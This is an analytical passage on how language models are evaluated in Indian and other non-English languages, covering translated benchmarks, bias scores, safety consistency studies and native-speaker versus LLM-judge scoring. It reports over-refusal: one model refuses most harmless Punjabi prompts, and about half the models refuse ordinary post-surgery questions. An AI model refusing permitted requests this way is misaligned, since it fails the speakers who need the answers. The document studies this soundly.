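Developers often test models in other languages by translating MMLU, a popular benchmark of English exam questions covering 57 subjects. To examine how well the questions suit this use, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 of them. By majority vote, 28% needed knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

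The problem varies greatly by subject. About 68% of the humanities questions needed such knowledge, but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics did, so a physics test loses little when translated.

Singh and colleagues also found that the choice of questions affects which model looks best. They ranked 14 models on the whole reviewed set, then on each part of it. Rankings moved by an average of 3.7 positions on the culturally neutral questions and 7.3 on the culturally specific ones. Part of this difference is to be expected, because neutral questions make up 72% of the whole set, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one, and a smaller set of questions gives noisier rankings.

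Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested the objection in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They ranked 30 models by benchmark score and compared the rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for CMMLU, a benchmark of real Chinese exam questions. It was 0.47 for machine-translated MMLU and 0.49 for a version translated by humans.

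All three figures are for Chinese, and only one comes from a localized benchmark, but the abstract generalizes the finding to all localized benchmarks. With 30 models, chance could also explain some of the difference. Still, the small gain from human translation suggests that the problem with translated MMLU is more its content than its wording.

In the same study, two translated tests, of science questions (0.82) and maths problems (0.86), matched the votes of Chinese users better than the local exam did, which is awkward for Sitaram's case. Tests of this kind of reasoning seem to translate well. But the languages in this part of the study were Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, which all have plenty of digital text, and the tests may not work as well in a language with less, such as Hausa.

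The objection is therefore partly right. Translated tests are good enough for comparing a model's maths or physics across languages, provided someone checks the wording. But they are a poor way to find out whether a model knows local law, customs or medicine, and many questions that matter for safety and fairness depend on that knowledge.

### Differences in safety

Safeguards have been weaker in some low-resource languages, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that safety training rarely happens outside English. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) measured how consistently models behave across 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Researchers who knew the region wrote 500 prompts in English, which native speakers then translated. The prompts covered local issues such as caste, religion, health rumors and politics, and included 125 harmless ones for comparison.

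Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o Mini and Grok-3, produced 60,000 replies. An LLM judge, GPT-4o, labelled each reply safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. For a given model, the replies to all translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

That figure sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model's reply gets its usual label 84% of the time in each language, independently. All twelve labels would then match only about 12% of the time, because 0.84 multiplied by itself twelve times is about 0.12. The count also treats a refusal in Hindi and a safe answer in Odia as a disagreement, although neither reply harms anyone. Mistakes by the judge lower the figure further. (Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.)

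Across models, the share of safe replies ranged from 5% for Qwen 1.5 to 84% for Grok-3. Within a single model, the standard deviation between languages was 4 to 14 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of language on this test. Language still made a difference, with more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi and more refusals and unclear answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. One Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi, so it would have failed Punjabi speakers more often by refusing than by giving unsafe answers.

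Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's opening example is harder to interpret. The question of whether Brahmins are superior to other castes was marked unsafe in English and Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. They take this as a sign of weaker protection in the last three languages. But in their method the labels describe the model's replies, which would mean the English and Hindi replies were worse.

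### Why a lower bias score may not mean a fairer model

Bias scores have a different problem, which Kumar (2026) examined in October in *Lost in Translation*. Kumar tested ten small open models in eight languages, using 362 English items and machine translations of them. Most of the items came from two well-known bias benchmarks. Each item pairs a stereotyped sentence with one that goes against the stereotype. For instance, a sentence about a nurse finishing a night shift might be followed by either "She was exhausted" or "He was exhausted".

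The score compares how probable each sentence is under the model. If *a* is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped sentence and *b* that of the other, the score is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotyped sentence.

The English average was 0.536. The average was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and other language, with the largest drop in Hindi, to 0.506. This drop does not by itself show that the models are less biased in Hindi. Kumar first checked whether it was noise by rewording the English items and scoring them again. Rewording typically moved a model's average by 0.008, compared with the drop of 0.030 in Hindi. The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain, but the drop in Spanish was not.

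So the drop was real in some languages, but it did not show that the models were fairer. A model's scores on English items correlated only weakly with its scores on their translations (0.23, compared with 0.48 for rewordings in English). Individual scores in the other languages were generally as far from 0.5 as in English. The models still had preferences, but on different items, and these partly cancelled out in the average. For example, a model that scores 0.7 on one Hindi item and 0.3 on another has a neutral average of 0.5, although it leans strongly on both.

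Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause. An LLM judged 69% of the translations fully faithful, and the drop was nearly as large on those alone. However, no native speaker reviewed the translations. Kumar also had to discard 37 of them because the two sentences had become identical, mostly in languages where the pronoun does not mark gender. Choudhury had described this fault in Bangla three years earlier.

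Kumar cannot say whether the models' stereotypes differ in Hindi or whether translation changed the items' meaning. The translated items also cover only the stereotypes in the English test, not local ones such as those about caste.

### Tests and ordinary use

Most of these comparisons use short tasks with a single right answer, but people mostly use chatbots for other things. Wu and colleagues sorted 10,000 real requests in each of six languages, including English, and found that 30% to 45% were writing tasks. Yet 66.5% of the benchmark papers they reviewed dealt only with tasks such as classification or multiple choice, and 23.5% only with producing text. Maths made up just 3% to 7% of the requests, so the translated maths test that agreed so well with Chinese users' votes covers something few of those users ask for.

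The requests came from two research sites, so they may not represent the public either. They also don't cover cases such as a farmer who mixes Hindi with Bhojpuri, spells words as they sound and asks a follow-up question. IndicSafe used single prompts in standard scripts and cut replies off at 200 tokens.

A gap in scores also doesn't translate directly into a gap in usefulness. Hu and colleagues admit that researchers in this field usually assume the two are linked without testing it. A ten-point deficit in Telugu might be a minor nuisance to someone drafting a letter but a serious danger to someone asking about a drug dose. Someone who knows Telugu has to read the answers to tell these cases apart.

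## Judgements by native speakers

In three of Sitaram's projects (Pariksha, Health-Pariksha and Samiksha), Karya's workers scored chatbots' answers in their native languages, and LLM judges scored many of the same answers.

### Pariksha

Watts, Gumma and colleagues compared 30 models across ten Indian languages in *PARIKSHA* (2024). For each language, native speakers wrote five questions on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu question asked why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

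Workers compared answers in pairs and also rated each answer on its own for language, usefulness and made-up content. Three workers judged each item, giving about 90,000 evaluations. GPT-4, used as an LLM judge, did the same tasks.

In pairwise comparison, the workers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict at 0.49. These figures are close, but the comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because the majority verdict of three people is more consistent than one person's. In standalone evaluation, the workers' agreement was 0.49, but GPT-4's agreement with them was only 0.31, and 0.24 on the cultural questions.

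GPT-4 also judged answers too leniently. When workers had found made-up content in both answers, GPT-4 still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the workers. It ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than the workers did.

People and GPT-4 agreed more about which models were best overall. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of models that appear in the same order in both. It is 1 if all pairs match and 0 if half do. Tau averaged 0.76 for the pairwise rankings and 0.65 for the standalone ones, so about 88% and 83% of pairs matched. For Bengali, the standalone tau was only 0.43. The averages may be high partly because Pariksha included several weak older models that came near the bottom in every language. Twenty questions per language is also a small number for ranking 12 to 20 models.

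### Questions from a cataract clinic

In *HEALTH-PARIKSHA*, Gumma, Raghunath and Sitaram (2024) tested models on questions that cataract patients at an Indian hospital and their relatives had sent to a WhatsApp chatbot. One person asked how long "saving" (shaving) should be avoided after surgery, and a model replied that the patient should not be saved for more than 15 days. When people asked about going back to their "native place" after the operation, around half of the models refused to answer.

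GPT-4o rated answers from 24 models for factual correctness, coherence, conciseness and closeness in meaning to a doctor-approved answer. Native speakers rated only closeness in meaning, for five models on 183 questions, with one speaker per answer. Their ratings put the five models in the same order as GPT-4o's did in every language except Telugu, which had only 14 questions.

This is good evidence for using LLM judges in the narrow case where they have a correct answer to compare with. It also complicates the claim that judges are too generous. GPT-4o's average was higher than the speakers' in only one of the 25 combinations of model and language, its own answers in Hindi. Having the doctor's answer may have made it stricter, but most open-ended questions don't come with an approved answer.

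The test was probably easier than the clinic's real workload. GPT-4 had drafted the approved answers, and the researchers kept only the questions for which a doctor had accepted the draft unchanged. This removed the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong.

Gumma and colleagues report that factual correctness was lower outside English. Qwen2.5-72B, the best model in English, averaged 1.62 out of 2 there and 1.21 in Hindi. But 666 of the 749 questions were in English and only 19 in Hindi, and no native speaker checked GPT-4o's factual scores. (The published Tamil scores are a copy of the Kannada ones.)

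### How Samiksha works

Samiksha began with a health pilot in 2025. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) collected 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and tested three models. Workers' scores correlated at only about 0.13 with those of the LLM judges, while the two judges' scores correlated at 0.40 with each other. The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, so their scores varied too little to track anyone else's closely.

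Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe the full study in *Samiksha* (2026). It had five steps:

1. Researchers interviewed 14 CSOs about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. They condensed the interviews into topics such as maternal health, loans and inheritance.
2. Karya trained native speakers and paid them to write questions that they would genuinely ask. A Kannada speaker with diabetes, for example, disliked taking tablets and asked how to manage without them.
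3. Language experts checked the questions and rejected any that were vague, sounded like an exam or contained personal details.
4. Seventeen models answered in the language of the question, in at most 400 words.
5. Native speakers scored 14 of the models, and four LLM judges scored all 17. The researchers had left three models out of the human scoring because their answers were plainly faulty, such as Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

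The finished benchmark has 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English. The questions cover health, law, education and finance. Native speakers made about 150,000 assessments, some standalone and some pairwise.

In standalone evaluation, the worker gives each answer four marks from 1 to 3. For content and language, an answer gets 3 if it has no faults, 2 if it has one and 1 if it has more. The trust mark shows whether the worker would trust the answer completely (3), trust it after checking it (2) or want an expert to look at it (1). The last mark is for whether the answer reflects the local context completely (3), partially (2) or not at all (1). The overall score is the average.

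Suppose an answer leaves out an important detail but has no language errors. The worker would trust the answer after checking it, and thinks it reflects the local context only partly. Its score is (2 + 3 + 2 + 2) / 4 = 2.25.

The scale is crude, since an answer with one spelling mistake gets the same language mark as one that is difficult to understand, if the worker ticks nothing else. When a worker cannot judge the local context, that choice is recorded as −1, and the published formula does not exclude it. If the average included that number, the answer in the example would drop to 1.5 because a worker was unsure.

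### First and last place for GPT-5

The LLM judges ranked OpenAI's GPT-5 first, but it came last of 14 models in the native speakers' standalone scores. Overall, Kendall's tau between the human and LLM rankings was 0.27, which means they put about 64% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox". They suspect that LLM judges reward patterns of writing that people care less about. They read a sample of the answers and found GPT-5's long, abstract and full of jargon, with too little advice that someone in India could act on. They conclude that LLM judges cannot replace human evaluators.

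But in pairwise comparisons, native speakers placed GPT-5 second, close behind Google's Gemma-3-27B, nearly matching the judges' verdict. The GPT-5 result alone therefore cannot show that the judges were wrong about what people prefer, because people's verdict depended on how the researchers asked.

Either human ranking could be misleading. Workers who score an answer on its own are partly counting faults, and a long answer gives them more places to find some. In a direct comparison, the same answer may win because it covers more. Pariksha's workers slightly preferred longer answers. GPT-5 came last, but only 0.25 points behind the top model.

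Samiksha's low tau is also weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. Tau was much higher in Pariksha, but Samiksha's human scoring left out the weakest models, and the remaining models had similar average scores. People and judges are more likely to disagree about the order of models that are nearly equal.

Together, the projects show that LLM judges are unreliable at scoring single answers in Indian languages when they have no approved answer for comparison. The evidence that they misjudge people's overall preferences is weaker. The findings still support Sitaram's advice to compare a judge's ratings with people's before using it, but the check should cover both single-answer scores and overall preferences.

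The researchers also tried to improve two of the judges by adding human-scored examples to their prompts. The examples came from the same language and domain as the answer being judged, and two workers had agreed fully on each. For a judge based on the Indian model Sarvam-M, tau with people rose by 80%, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. A judge based on Qwen3, which had agreed with people better from the start, improved only a little.

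The examples taught the judge to copy the workers' standalone scores. GPT-5 fell to sixth in the Sarvam-M judge's ranking, which brought that ranking closer to the workers' standalone ranking but further from their pairwise one. Gemma, the workers' favorite in pairwise comparison, also moved down. Researchers who tune a judge this way first need to decide whether they want it to reproduce people's standalone scores or their pairwise judgements.

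### Mistakes that need local knowledge

Samiksha's most persuasive evidence comes from individual answers. A Bengali speaker asked why paying the electricity bill online saves money and whether it is safe. The answer recommended the Bangladeshi payment services bKash, Nagad and Rocket instead of Indian ones such as PhonePe. Someone else asked about paid leave for training and got an answer based on Bangladeshi labor law.

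The prompts did not say where the user lived, and most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, so the models' guess was understandable, but it would have been useless to the person in Kolkata. A chatbot could avoid the problem by asking which country the user is in. The LLM judges were at a disadvantage because they were told to infer the cultural context from the language and the question, which could lead them to approve the Bangladeshi answer.

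Some failures were less obvious. A Kannada speaker asked what services the health center in their village offered and whether it performed surgery. The chatbot began as though it had information about that center, but then described health centers in general.

The researchers also held workshops with 11 experts from six CSOs. The health experts warned that when a problem is urgent, a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor. People who are afraid of a diagnosis may choose the remedy and delay care they need. A worker could give such an answer full marks, since every sentence might be correct, relevant and familiar. Recognising the danger requires knowledge of how patients behave, which a native speaker may not have.

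Education experts made a similar point about career advice. The models tended to recommend courses in digital technology, but a CSO from Nagaland, in the north-east, said that young people there often hope to move to a big city and train in beauty and spa work.

### What the scores cannot settle

The human averages are a weak basis for choosing a model, because across the 14 models the mean was 2.57 out of 3 with a standard deviation of only 0.06. The choice of model matters more in some languages. The best and worst models were 0.73 points apart in Assamese, compared with 0.17 in Kannada.

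Despite the high average marks, workers were often unhappy with the answers. In pairwise comparisons, they called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time. In Tamil, they called both bad 39.3% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 2.57, and suggests that the standalone marks are too generous or that workers used a different standard when they saw two answers together.

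Native speakers gave Hindi answers an average of 2.65 and Indian English answers 2.61, which seems to count against Sitaram's claim of a gap between English and other languages. Scores from LLM judges did show a gap, averaging 2.74 for Indian English and 2.60 for Hindi. But different people scored each language, on different questions, and those who read the English answers may have expected more. Neither pair of averages establishes whether the gap exists. A fairer test would have bilingual speakers score answers to the same questions in both languages.

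The trust mark records whether workers would trust an answer, not whether the answer is accurate. Workers in the pilot rated whether answers seemed accurate and found this hard, so the full study asked about trust instead. That is a more reasonable question for someone without medical or legal training, but a wrong answer that sounds confident can get full marks. CIP wrote before the launch that experts had checked a sample of the workers' assessments and that the two groups' views aligned. Bhat and colleagues describe a rating exercise with experts but give no figure for agreement.

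Samiksha was not designed as a safety test. Its questions reflect everyday needs rather than attempts to make a model misbehave, and Hamna and colleagues noted that the pilot's questions tended to be about less urgent problems. Pariksha did include a small safety check in Hindi, but its researchers used GPT-4 and a list of toxic words for the scoring, citing ethical concerns about using workers. The three projects therefore provide much more evidence about quality and local relevance than about the safety differences that other studies have measured.

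It is also unclear whom the workers represent. Microsoft's project page for *PARIKSHA* says that they "represent the average Indian", but the researchers collected no demographic details beyond native language. The 15 people who wrote the pilot's questions were aged 19 to 36, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school.

### Evidence from other teams

No independent team seems to have repeated Samiksha. CIP says a group in Sri Lanka ran a small version of the process and found major gaps in how models perform there, but it gives no numbers.

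*Inspect India Evals* (2026), another Indian project, provides some indirect evidence. It tested five open models and found that they did well on several safety tasks but worse on Indian cultural knowledge and social bias. This fits the workers' complaints about local context, though it also suggests that a model with weak cultural knowledge can still do well on safety.

*IndicTalk* (2026) is more favorable to LLM judges. Graduate students who between them spoke nine Indian languages rated 180 conversations. Both they and an LLM judge generally preferred conversations in the language's own script to those in Latin letters. But ten conversations per language and script is a small sample, and agreement on a broad trend doesn't show that the judge scored individual conversations well.

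AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, collects judgements from the public through its *Indic LLM-Arena*, which could help check Samiksha's rankings. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark built with experts in 12 languages. Experts are better placed than ordinary users to judge facts, so this design could fill the gap that Samiksha's trust mark leaves, though it may be worse at showing what ordinary people would ask.

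### Is it too expensive?

Hamna and colleagues say that having only humans evaluate tens of thousands of answers would cost too much and take too long. The pilot paid workers Rs 20 for each evaluation. At that rate, having one person score every answer from all 14 models would cost about Rs 6.7 million (roughly $75,000), not counting training, coordination and software. Native speakers gave standalone scores to about a tenth of those answers. Comparing every pair of models on every question would take more than two million judgements.

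These obstacles are serious for a university or a CSO, but they are a poor excuse for a large AI company. Scoring one new model's answers to all 23,785 questions would cost roughly $5,000 in workers' pay. Evaluations in the earlier projects took four or five minutes each, so the work would take up to 2,000 hours, which a hundred people could finish in a week. Finding and training enough speakers would be harder for a language with fewer speakers than Hindi or Tamil.

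Both Samiksha papers recommend combining people with LLM judges but divide the work differently. Hamna and colleagues would have LLM judges rank models and sort the answers, while people check the most important or risky cases. Bhat and colleagues would have people assess overall quality and use LLM judges to find specific types of error.

The second plan fits the GPT-5 dispute better, but it relies on judges for work they have often done badly. Pariksha's judge missed grammatical mistakes and made-up content, and the pilot's judges overlooked missing information and subtle factual errors. Before using a judge to look for any of these faults, researchers should test how well it finds that fault in the language being evaluated. They should also have people score a random sample of the answers, because a judge that misses a dangerous answer will not flag it for human review.

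Combining an LLM judge with native speakers is easier to defend when the judge's task is simple. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used an LLM to label whether models had refused a request, and a native speaker of each Indian language reviewed 320 of the LLM's labels. The reviewers could see each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Hiding the labels would have made the check stronger with little extra work.
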